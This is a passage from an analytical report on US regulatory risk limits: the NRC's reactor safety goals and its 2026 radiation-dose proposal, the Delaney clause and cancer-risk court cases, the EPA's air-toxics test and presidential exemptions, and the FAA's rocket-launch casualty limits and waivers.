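In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Their containments were an early General Electric design with a small volume, in which pressure rises quickly when the core melts. About 30 US reactors had the same design or a similar one. Operators can keep such a containment from failing by venting gas, but the gas carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent traps most of that material, and several European countries had installed filters after earlier accidents.

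In March 2012 the NRC ordered these plants to have reliable vents. It treated the order as a matter of adequate protection, so the plants could not object to the cost. In November 2012 NRC staff recommended requiring filters as well, at about $15 million per reactor. Their calculations did not show that the benefits would cover the cost, but they argued that the calculations were uncertain and that a containment likely to fail in a meltdown needed a further layer of defence.

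An illustrative reactor shows why the arithmetic went against them. Its core melts once in 50,000 years, and each time a filter would spare the population a total of one million person-rem. (A rem is 10 millisieverts, and a person-rem is one rem to one person.) If the reactor has 25 years left to run, the filter would prevent 500 person-rem on average:

0.00002 × 25 × 1,000,000 = 500 person-rem

At $2,000 per person-rem, the value the NRC then used, the benefit is $1 million. Avoided property damage would have to add another $14 million to cover the cost.

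The result depends heavily on the assumed accident frequency. At one meltdown in about 3,300 years of operation, the health benefits alone would justify the cost of the same filter. That is close to the worldwide rate up to 2011, by a crude count of five power reactors with major core accidents in roughly 14,500 years of combined operation. The count mixes very different designs, and three of the five accidents came from one tsunami, so it is a poor estimate for an American plant. But it helps explain why staff did not want to rely on the calculated figure.

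In March 2013 the Commission compromised by ordering vents that would keep working after a core had melted and telling staff to study filters as part of a possible regulation. By 2015 staff had calculated that the cancer risk near these plants was well below the NRC's objective even without filters. They no longer recommended filters, but asked to publish for public comment a draft of what the regulation might contain, including a way of pumping water into a damaged reactor or its containment. The Commission ended the work in August 2015 and relied on the existing order. Commissioner Jeff Baran dissented and wanted the Commission to hear from the public before deciding.

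The health objectives may have been the wrong test for a filter, because neither counts contaminated land. The Fukushima accident caused no known prompt deaths from radiation, but it forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes. NRC staff had noted the omission of land contamination in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and in 2000 they proposed adding a general statement about the environment. After Fukushima, the advisory committee wanted the agency to explore a broader change. In 2013 the Commission decided only to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, where property damage does count, and said that economic consequences did not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection.

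### What a policy statement cannot settle

The filter decision was about new requirements for existing plants. *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989) was about whether the NRC could use a policy statement to rule out an argument in a licensing case. A local group wanted the agency to consider design changes at the Limerick nuclear plant, near Philadelphia, that would reduce the harm from a severe accident, as part of the environmental review that federal law requires. The NRC refused, relying on its 1985 policy statement on severe accidents. In that statement, it had concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk and said it would deal with the subject for all plants together.

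The Third Circuit ruled for the group on this point because a policy statement is not a regulation and so could not excuse the NRC from considering the alternatives. The court also doubted that one general conclusion could cover every site, because the consequences of an accident depend on how many people live nearby. The case concerned a different policy statement, but the same reasoning would apply to the safety goals. The NRC cannot cite them to avoid a question that another law requires it to examine, just as a plant's opponents cannot use them to stop a licence.

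### Part 53: from a proposed limit to the applicant's own number

The goals came closest to being binding in Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors that Congress asked for in 2019. The usual surrogates suit reactors with solid fuel cooled by ordinary water, but "core damage" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. The health objectives apply to any design, so NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made them a requirement.

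The industry objected that this would turn a policy goal into a licensing standard. A plant's opponents could then challenge its risk calculations in a hearing, and the calculated cancer risk depends on uncertain assumptions about low doses of radiation. In 1990, the Commission had given uncertainty as its reason for keeping the objectives out of licensing. With a fixed number, however, every applicant would know in advance how safe a plant had to be, and the agency could not accept a weaker standard in a private negotiation.

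The companies did not object to the numbers themselves. In a licensing method published in 2019, the industry wrote that the average risks "shall not exceed" 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. The NRC endorsed the method, with clarifications, in 2020. But the method was voluntary guidance, so an applicant who did not want to use those figures could propose another approach.

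In March 2024 the Commission told staff to remove the health objectives from the draft. The version it published that October let each applicant propose its own measure of overall plant risk, with a target for the NRC to approve. Applicants could still choose the health objectives. The draft kept one binding accident figure, a dose limit of 25 rem at the site boundary for the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. The final rule of March 2026 appears to keep this approach. The agency had received 152 submissions containing 915 comments, and about 20 pages of its reply cover the safety criteria (NRC, 2026).

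An applicant's own target gains some force once the NRC approves it, but targets can differ between plants. In 2020, the Commission described its policy on the safety goals as providing "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors", but a minimum that applicants may replace with another figure is closer to a guidance value.

### Binding dose limits since 1991

The radiation limits have much more legal force than the safety goals because they are regulations. They apply to every facility the NRC licenses, including hospitals and universities. A member of the public may receive up to 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year from a licensed activity, the same as the British limit. A worker may receive up to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, two and a half times the British limit. By British regulators' arithmetic, a worker exposed at the American limit has a yearly risk of death of about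 2 in 1,000, twice the level that HSE considers tolerable.

The NRC has refused to move the worker limit in either direction. When it last rewrote the regulations in 1991, it declined to follow the international radiation protection commission, which was reducing its own recommendation to an average of 2 rem a year. In 2012 NRC staff wanted to prepare for a lower limit, and the Commission said no. The NRC received three petitions in 2015 to raise the worker limit to 10 rem and the public limit to match, on the grounds that low doses of radiation are harmless or even beneficial. It rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for that claim.

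Below the limits, facilities must still keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This requirement is also legally binding, but it sets no numerical limit. When it rejected the petitions, the NRC explained that a facility complies by taking reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, even if it does not reach the lowest possible dose.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. He also directed the agency to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further protection is necessary. The NRC responded in the summer of 2026 with a proposed rule that keeps the main limits and removes ALARA.

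| Subject | Current regulation or practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to the public | 100 millirem a year | Same limit, but the NRC could grant variances case by case if the facility has adequate controls |
| Dose to workers | 5 rem a year | Same limit, but facilities could plan to exceed it if a worker's dose stays within a limit over several years |
| Doses below the limits | As low as is reasonably achievable | Specific precautions required above set doses |
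| Radioactive air emissions | Constraint of 10 millirem a year to a member of the public | 25 millirem, or a higher figure below the public limit if cutting emissions is not worth the cost |
| Unplanned doses above the main limits | Facilities must report them | An assessment of the dose over five years replaces the reporting criteria |
| Analysis of design accidents | Some doses must be "well within" or a "small fraction of" a limit | A single criterion of 10 rem, in guidance |

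The current regulations allow workers to exceed 5 rem in "planned special exposures", but the NRC considers the conditions burdensome. The proposal would add an easier route. It would also let a facility apply for higher limits for visitors to land it controls and for the general public. Under the definition used here, this is erosion through exemptions. How serious it would be depends on how often the NRC grants exemptions and what conditions it attaches.

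Facilities would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", taking more precautions as the expected dose rises. Most of the steps for workers already exist. Training starts at 100 millirem a year and individual monitoring at 500. Planned guidance would let facilities reject a further precaution if it costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it prevents. For example, a facility could reject extra shielding that would save ten workers 0.2 rem each, or two person-rem in total, if it cost more than $10,400. Facilities would not need to do this analysis for doses to members of the public below 25 millirem a year.

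The NRC says many companies now spend far more than $5,200 per person-rem because ALARA gives them no clear stopping point and they fear enforcement. This resembles the complaint about British dose targets. In response, the NRC would replace a binding duty with precautions at fixed doses, whereas British regulators have proposed higher guidance numbers and left the duty in place.

The scientific argument for the change is weaker than the administrative one. The agency rejected determinate limits because it found no agreed dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. It cites an analysis concluding that any threshold could be no higher than 1 rem, well below the worker limit. It therefore still treats the linear model as the best available basis for its standards. The NRC now holds that reducing doses below the public limit is not necessary in itself and serves mainly to keep a margin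 below the limit. But under the linear model, lowering a dose from 90 to 40 millirem prevents some cancers.

The NRC assumes 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 people for each rem, so a person who receives 10 millirem every year for 70 years has an extra risk of dying from cancer of about 35 in 100,000. At the higher emissions figure of 25 millirem, the extra risk is about 87 in 100,000, or roughly 12 in a million per year. That is six times the cancer objective in the safety goals, although the emissions figure applies to the most exposed neighbour and the objective applies to an average. The agency replies that both risks are small compared with the 20% of Americans who die of cancer anyway.

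Few existing facilities seem to need a higher constraint. When the EPA studied emissions from 412 facilities for its own air rules, it found that most caused doses of no more than 1 millirem a year and none exceeded 10. The EPA currently leaves these emissions to the NRC because it judged that the 10-millirem constraint gave the public an "ample margin of safety". It might have to make that judgement again if the constraint rises to 25 millirem. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, a small sum across all the country's licensed facilities.

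New reactors may benefit more than existing ones. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and did not expect major changes at existing large plants, but that companies designing smaller reactors could move faster. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, points out that people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. These accounts are compatible, because existing plants can keep their present programmes while a new design could save money by planning for doses closer to the limit.

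A companion proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would make it harder for the agency to demand design changes once construction has begun. It would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the benefits and risks to society justified it. The NRC has not yet written the guidance for those assessments, and the safety goals offer little help because neither health objective depends on how many people live near the plant.

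In July the NRC expected to finish the radiation rule within months. It was still a proposal when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in late August in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, had already stopped using ALARA.

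## US cancer-risk limits in statutes, rules and court

American courts have seldom ruled on the NRC's safety goals, but they have often ruled on how much cancer risk other federal agencies may allow. Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer, however small the risk, and the courts enforced the ban literally. The Supreme Court required workplace regulators to show a significant risk before acting and mentioned one in 1,000 as an example, which became a working benchmark. The EPA adopted a presumptive limit of about one in 10,000 for toxic air pollution, and Congress and the courts accepted it. Since 2025, the president has exempted about 200 facilities from air-pollution standards but has not changed that limit.

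These are lifetime risks, while most of the Dutch and British rules use yearly figures. The EPA assumes 70 years of exposure to air pollution, so one in 10,000 over a lifetime is about 1.4 in a million per year. That is close to the Dutch limit near chemical plants, but the EPA counts cases of cancer, which the Dutch calculation leaves out.

### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress wrote into food law that no additive is safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congressman James Delaney had proposed the wording after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. Scientists told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. In 1960 Congress added a nearly identical clause for dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics.

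By the 1980s the FDA could estimate the risk. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA argued that the law did not apply to risks below one in a million, which it considered trivial.

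The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won in *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Circuit, 1987). The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, noting that eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxin every 250 days would be riskier. But they held, "with some reluctance", that the FDA had no discretion once it found that a dye caused cancer in animals. Congress had let the agency weigh exposure and other factors for every other kind of hazard. A House committee had also rejected the exception that the FDA now claimed, after hearing scientists ask for it.

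The court saw that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer that could not use a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye with a one in 10 million risk of other toxic effects, because the law tolerated some risk from hazards other than cancer. The judges still thought that Congress could reasonably have chosen a strict rule, because the public was alarmed about cancer, dyes seemed inessential, and Congress could change the law later.

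The EPA, which regulates pesticides, tried the same argument for four of them in 1988. The clause applied to these pesticides because their residues became more concentrated in processed foods such as raisins and tomato products. A pesticide that did not concentrate could escape the ban even if it was more dangerous. The EPA wanted to avoid this result by ignoring negligible risks. It generally defined these as a lifetime risk of one in a million or less, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Ninth Circuit set the EPA's decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), writing, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct."

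*The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross) explains that the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause. For these residues, the EPA must now find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which in practice allows the one-in-a-million benchmark that the court had rejected.

Agencies applied the clause less strictly than courts interpreted it. The 1960 law let manufacturers keep selling established dyes for two and a half years while they tested them, but it also let the FDA extend that period. In 1987 three dyes were still on the provisional list, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the extensions. The EPA was slow to act after it lost in court. It proposed to revoke the processed-food limits for the four pesticides, but GAO found that it had not yet revoked the related limits for raw crops, although its own policy required it to.

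The clause still applies to dyes. Red No. 3, one of the three on the provisional list, remained approved for food until January 2025, when the FDA revoked the approval and gave food manufacturers two years to stop using the dye. The FDA cited the Delaney clause, even though it believed that the mechanism by which the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

### How one in 1,000 became a benchmark at work

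In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy for carcinogens was to set the limit at the lowest feasible level unless industry could prove that a higher one was safe. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit, placing the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the old limit probably posed a significant risk.

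Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality rather than a majority, explained "significant" with two examples. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-1,000 chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that significant. This left a millionfold gap between the examples, and Stevens added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

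OSHA nevertheless had a strong reason to use the higher figure, one in 1,000. It now had to prove significance every time it regulated a carcinogen, and this was the only level the justices had suggested would be enough. The agency began estimating the risk over a 45-year working life and comparing it with that figure. When it readopted the 1 ppm benzene limit in 1987, it estimated about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 per 1,000 at the new one.

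Even the new limit therefore left workers with ten times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA uses one in 1,000 to show that it may regulate, and how far it then goes depends on what employers can feasibly do. Spread over 45 years, that figure is one in 45,000 per year. This is far below HSE's ceiling of one in 1,000 per year for workers, but OSHA treats its figure as a reason to start looking for improvements rather than as a ceiling.

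A court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency skips the calculation. In 1989 OSHA set limits for 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992, largely because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Stevens's number was not legally binding, but using it was the safest way for OSHA to meet the binding requirement to show significant risk.

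The National Academies say one reason to tolerate more risk at work than elsewhere is that workers earn an income from the activity, and some studies have found that more dangerous jobs pay more. People who live next to a chemical plant usually get nothing for the risk.

### The vinyl chloride ruling

The 1970 Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". This standard was hard to apply to vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC plastic, because it has no known safe dose. Applying the standard literally might have closed the industry. In 1976 the EPA instead required the best available pollution controls, because it judged that the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It proposed a stricter standard in 1977 but withdrew the proposal in 1985, and the Natural Resources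 Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1987, a judge asked at the hearing about a pollutant that was certain to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. The court held that the EPA had substituted feasibility for health. The agency first had to decide what level of emissions was safe, based only on the risk to health. It could then consider cost and technology when choosing the margin of safety.

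NRDC won the case but did not get the rule it had asked for, which would have excluded cost altogether. The court also said that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk. It left the EPA to judge what risk was acceptable and did not set a numerical limit.

The EPA consulted on four approaches to setting a cancer-risk limit for benzene in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988): judge each type of plant individually, accept up to one expected cancer case a year, cap the highest individual risk at one in 10,000, or cap it at one in a million. Travis (1988) argued for a level that took account of how many people were exposed, which neither cap on individual risk did.

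### The two-step test

In its final rule, EPA (1989) combined elements of these approaches. It promised to limit lifetime cancer risk to about one in a million for as many people as possible and to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person. The second figure applies to the maximum individual risk, the estimated chance of cancer for someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years.

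The EPA uses a cancer risk of one in 10,000 as a presumptive limit, which means it normally treats a risk up to that level as acceptable but also considers the number of people exposed, the expected number of cancers and the uncertainty of the estimates. It aims for a risk of one in a million. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the EPA expected the new rules to cut benzene emissions by 20,000 tons within two years.

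Congress rewrote this part of the Clean Air Act in 1990. The EPA now had to first set standards based on the best pollution controls already in use, then, within eight years, examine the remaining risk. If the most exposed person near any plant of a given type still had a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the EPA had to set whatever further standards were needed for an ample margin of safety. The Act preserved the EPA's interpretation of that phrase, published on 14 September 1989. Because Congress itself had referred to that document, it was hard to argue that the agency was treating mere guidance as binding.

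The EPA applies the test to a whole category of plants, and the plant with the highest estimated risk often determines the result. Suppose that plant emits ethylene oxide, a gas used to make plastics and sterilise medical devices. The highest concentration at any home is 0.08 micrograms per cubic metre, and each microgram adds a lifetime cancer risk of about 5 in 1,000:

maximum individual risk = 0.08 × 0.005 = 4 in 10,000

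| Stage | Highest concentration at a home (micrograms per cubic metre) | Lifetime cancer risk | What the EPA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new controls | 0.08 | 4 in 10,000 | Normally finds the risk unacceptable and requires a reduction without considering cost |
| After the first step | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 | Normally finds the risk acceptable, then considers further controls and their cost |
| With optional leak controls | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 | Can require the controls if the benefit justifies the cost |
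| At the EPA's aim | 0.0002 | 1 in a million | Has no duty to make the plant reach this level |

In the second step, unlike the first, the EPA can consider cost when it decides whether to require the optional controls. If 50,000 people live near the plant and their average risk after the first step is 2 in 100,000, the plant will cause about one cancer in 70 years. Leak controls that halve the emissions would prevent half a case. At $1 million a year, they would cost $140 million per cancer prevented, and the EPA could reasonably decline to require them. At $20,000 a year, they would cost $2.8 million per cancer prevented, and the EPA would have a good case for requiring them.

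The result also depends on the estimate of how carcinogenic the gas is. EPA researchers concluded in 2016 that ethylene oxide was 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as the agency had thought. If the older estimate was 50 times lower, the same plant's estimated risk would have been 8 in a million, and it would have passed the first step without new controls.

### A number in the statute that is not a limit

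The 1990 Act left open whether the EPA had to bring every risk below one in a million or only review those above it. A court case about plants that make synthetic organic chemicals settled this. The EPA had set technology standards for these plants in 1994, and EPA (2006) examined the risk that remained. It put the highest individual risk at about one in 10,000, which was presumptively acceptable, and the final rule left the standards unchanged.

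NRDC argued that this was illegal because the risk was a hundred times the one-in-a-million figure in the Act. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the EPA. The Act required the agency to act when a risk reached one in a million and existing standards did not provide an ample margin of safety, but it did not require new standards to reduce the risk to that level. The court also relied on Congress's decision to preserve the 1989 approach, which had never treated one in a million as a ceiling.

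A number in a statute can therefore work as a screening value. The EPA must look again at a type of plant if the cancer risk from it exceeds one in a million, but may then leave it alone. The figure of one in 10,000, which does not appear in this part of the Act, has more effect on how much pollution people breathe.

The same test could also produce stricter rules when the evidence changed. In 2024, after the higher estimate for ethylene oxide, the EPA tightened its requirements on six pollutants at more than 200 petrochemical plants (Gardiner, 2026, *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*).

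### Exemptions since 2025

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a facility from an air-toxics standard for up to two years, and renew the exemption, if the technology to comply is not available and national security justifies it. According to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*, no president had used this power before Trump. In March 2025 his administration invited companies to apply by email. Olalde (2026) reports in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* that the EPA's own air-quality experts played no meaningful part in choosing who got an exemption.

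*How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) counts 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico that the president had exempted by October 2026. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* lists 68 coal-fired power plants in the first group. In July 2025 the president added the whole taconite iron-ore industry, 52 chemical plants and 41 medical sterilisers, according to NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*. He later exempted others, including coke ovens.

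Both legal conditions look doubtful in many of these cases. Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and found that the necessary equipment was readily available and that companies gave little detail about national security. The article also describes a steriliser near Richmond, Virginia, that leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide in April 2026, nine months after it got an exemption, although its permit allows only 400 pounds a year. The leak came from a faulty valve, so the new standards might not have prevented it.

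Not all of these standards came from the two-step risk test. The 2024 standards for coal plants, for instance, rested on a review of available technology. But cancer risk was a main reason for the stricter rules on sterilisers and chemical plants, and exemptions from those rules clearly weaken protection without changing the risk threshold. The EPA can still say that it presumes a risk above one in 10,000 to be unacceptable, while an exempt plant only has to meet the older standards.

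In the example above, a neighbour whose risk should have fallen from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would breathe the higher concentration for two more years. That adds about 9 in a million to their lifetime risk (3 in 10,000 × 2/70), which is small compared with the presumptive limit but several times the EPA's aim. Each renewal would add the same amount. Unlike the temporary Dutch exception for new homes, the American provision does not require a plan to bring the risk below the limit.

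The exemptions also give the administration time to change the standards. Gardiner reports that the EPA is rewriting the 2024 chemical-plant rule, so some companies may never have to comply with it. In September 2025, a court suspended the coal-plant lawsuit for six months because the EPA planned to repeal the relevant standards.

Other suits have moved further. Environmental groups challenged the chemical-plant exemptions in October 2025 and asked for judgment without a trial in March 2026, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the exemptions in May in its *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Opponents of the coke-oven exemptions made a similar request in February, in the Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary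 Judgment* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any of the exemptions is lawful. A lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles* that the outcome is hard to predict because there is no earlier case to follow.

### For and against a presumptive limit

The main argument for the EPA's two-step test is that it avoids the worst results of the alternatives. It would allow a dye with a risk of one in 19 billion, which the FDA had to ban under the Delaney clause. It would also reject the risk from a vinyl chloride plant that, under the EPA's old approach, could in principle have gone on causing certain harm because prevention was too expensive.

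A presumption also works better than a rigid limit when the science is uncertain. Few people spend 70 years at the most polluted spot near a plant, so the estimate usually overstates the risk to actual residents. When the estimate for ethylene oxide rose at least thirtyfold, a fixed cap on each plant's risk could have made some plants illegal immediately. Instead, the EPA was able to work out which controls were possible and give companies time to install them.

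The new estimate came out in 2016, but the EPA did not issue the stricter standards until 2024. Until then, people who lived near the plants got no benefit from the presumptive limit, because it guides the agency and does not bind the plants directly. A neighbour can complain that a plant breaches its emission standard, but cannot sue the plant simply because the local cancer risk is above one in 10,000.

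The EPA also has wide discretion below the limit. The 2008 ruling let it leave the most exposed people facing a risk a hundred times its stated aim. Because the EPA judges each category of plants separately, a family living near a refinery, a steriliser and a chemical plant may face a total risk above one in 10,000 even if no single plant exceeds that limit, a weakness the Dutch rules share.

The exemptions are weaker evidence against the design than they may seem, because the president can exempt plants from any air-toxics standard. He could have exempted the same plants even if Congress had made one in 10,000 an absolute limit for the EPA's standards. To prevent that, Congress would have had to narrow the exemption clause, for example by capping the number of renewals or requiring an independent finding that the technology was unavailable.

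## US rocket launches and airliner design: a binding and an advisory number in one agency

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses one risk number as a binding limit and another as advice. For commercial rocket launches, its regulations limit the risk to the public to 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. For airliners, its regulations require only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". The FAA interprets this as about one in a billion per flight hour in an advisory circular, which describes an acceptable way to comply. The FAA has raised the launch limit once and waived it several times. It has kept the airliner figure since at least 1988, but the figure gives no protection when a manufacturer misjudges how serious a failure would be.

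### Expected casualties

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. Expected casualties are the average number that a launch would cause if the operator could repeat it many times. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected casualties = probability of failure × debris area × population density

The debris area is the total area in which falling pieces would kill or seriously injure anyone present. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing while it crosses a thinly populated region. The debris area is 0.002 square kilometres, and two people live on each square kilometre:

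0.02 × 0.002 × 2 = 0.00008

That is 8 in 100,000, just within the limit. At a 4% chance of failure, the same launch would exceed it. Differences this large between estimates are normal. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) gives the example of the Delta II rocket, which had failed 9 times in 227 launches. Valid methods give estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failure on the next mission.

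A real analysis repeats the calculation along the whole flight path and adds the risks from toxic gas and from distant blast effects. The main limits, from eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the government's online edition of the regulations, are:

| Who is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
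| Staff of neighbouring operations as a whole | 2 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one member of that staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |

If the debris in the example could land anywhere in a region of 10,000 square kilometres with 20,000 residents, each resident's risk would be 4 in a billion, or 1/250 of the individual limit. A launch over such a region would exceed the collective limit before the individual one.

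Unlike the Dutch group-risk formula, expected casualties give no extra weight to large accidents. A separate requirement covers large accidents. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator does not control, the operator must be able to abort the flight or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. The rocket in the example would cause 0.004 expected casualties if it failed, so it would probably need an abort system.

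The limits also apply to each launch separately, regardless of how many there are in a year. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts up to 507 a year by 2036. If every operation were exactly at the collective limit, expected casualties would rise from 0.02 to 0.05 a year without any operation breaching the limit. A person exposed to a one-in-a-million risk from each of 100 launches a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the Dutch limit near chemical plants, although the American figure includes serious injuries.

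### From 30 in a million to 1 in 10,000

The FAA took its first limit on collective risk from the US Air Force, which ran the main launch sites. The limit allowed debris, toxic gas and blast each to cause up to 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under that limit, the Air Force replaced it with a limit of 100 per million for the three hazards combined. NASA made a similar change the same year, but the FAA's regulations still had the old limit.

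For a few years the FAA closed the gap with waivers. The FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013) let SpaceX exceed the blast limit if the collective risk stayed within 1 in 10,000, the figure that later became the rule. In March 2014 the agency allowed a risk of 165 in a million for a United Launch Alliance and Lockheed Martin mission, according to the FAA's *Office of Commercial Space Transportation; Amended Waiver for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014). It later raised this to 218 in a million. In 2016 it admitted that the calculation had wrongly included risks after the vehicle reached orbit, which the launch limit did not cover.

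The 2016 rule replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 and applied the same limit separately to returns from orbit. The FAA estimated that this would avoid 38 waivers over ten years. By its figures, each waiver cost the company and the agency about $220,000 to $440,000 in staff time.

The agency also decided to express the limit to one significant figure. A calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, so a launch with that risk could go ahead without a waiver. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that this put the commercial limit about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the calculations were too uncertain for the difference between 100 and 149 in a million to be meaningful.

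### Correction or erosion

There is a fairly good case for calling the change a correction. The FAA had borrowed its number from an agency with more experience, and that agency had revised it. By law, the FAA may regulate private launches only as far as safety requires, so a stricter limit for companies than for the government was hard to defend. The FAA also rejected Blue Origin's request for a looser limit of 1 in 1,000. Blue Origin argued that the government had sometimes accepted that much risk when its own spacecraft returned to Earth, and that companies should know what the real limit was. The FAA answered that a routine limit should be stricter than the risk an agency might accept in unusual circumstances.

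The safety record adds little to this case. The FAA noted that at least four commercial launches had exceeded the old limits without hurting anyone, but four launches at even 2 in 10,000 each add up to only 0.0008 expected casualties, so the absence of injuries is almost no evidence. The Air Force's 5,000 launches are not decisive either, because at 100 in a million they add up to only 0.5 expected casualties. The FAA itself used this reasoning when Orbital Sciences, another launch company, asked for a looser individual limit. It replied that a few thousand launches without casualties were to be expected at one in a million, and kept the limit.

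The change also raised the limit nearly fivefold, from 30 to as much as 149 in a million, for a launch whose risk came almost entirely from debris. The increase looks much smaller when the new limit of 100 in a million is compared with the sum of the three old limits, which is 90. The rocket in the example, at 80 in a million from debris, would have needed a waiver before 2016.

The rounding is the hardest part to defend. Uncertainty about a calculation could equally justify a margin below the limit, but the FAA chose one above it, which helped operators. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have allowed at most 95 in a million after rounding, but the FAA rejected this as still too precise. The new limit corrected an outdated number, but the rounding weakened it somewhat.

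### Pressure on the launch limits since 2020

The FAA adopted its current launch regulations, Part 450, in December 2020, and they are stricter in some ways than the earlier rules. For rockets that fly once, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allowed an individual risk of one in a million from each of three hazards, or three in a million in total. Part 450 applies one in a million to all three hazards together. It also counts risks to ships outside the launch and landing areas, without raising the collective limit to account for them.

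In December 2020 SpaceX asked the FAA for a waiver to exceed the limit on public risk in a test of its Starship rocket in Texas. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The binding limit gave the FAA clear grounds to act, and it suspended tests at the site that could affect public safety until SpaceX had investigated and the FAA had approved its corrections.

SpaceX got a different waiver in July 2024. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) doubled the collective limit to 2 in 10,000 for Starship flights that almost reach orbit. A mission that reaches orbit and returns has one limit for launch and another for re-entry, but a flight that falls just short of orbit has a single limit covering both. SpaceX wanted its flights to be treated like orbital missions, with up to 1 in 10,000 for each phase.

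The FAA had a good safety reason to grant the waiver. If Starship reached orbit and then broke down, it could fall almost anywhere, at a risk 40 to 50 times the limit. On the shorter path, debris would almost certainly land in the Indian Ocean. Without a waiver, the rule could have favoured the more dangerous flight plan. The FAA made the shorter path a condition of the waiver.

Other waivers suggest that a limit is poorly suited to the activity it governs. Spacecraft returning from orbit cross so much land that operators find the limit of 0.001 expected casualties per failure virtually impossible to meet, according to the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026). The committee, made up of industry and government members, reports that operators routinely seek waivers or approval of an alternative. It wants a blanket waiver for returning spacecraft until the FAA changes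 the rule.

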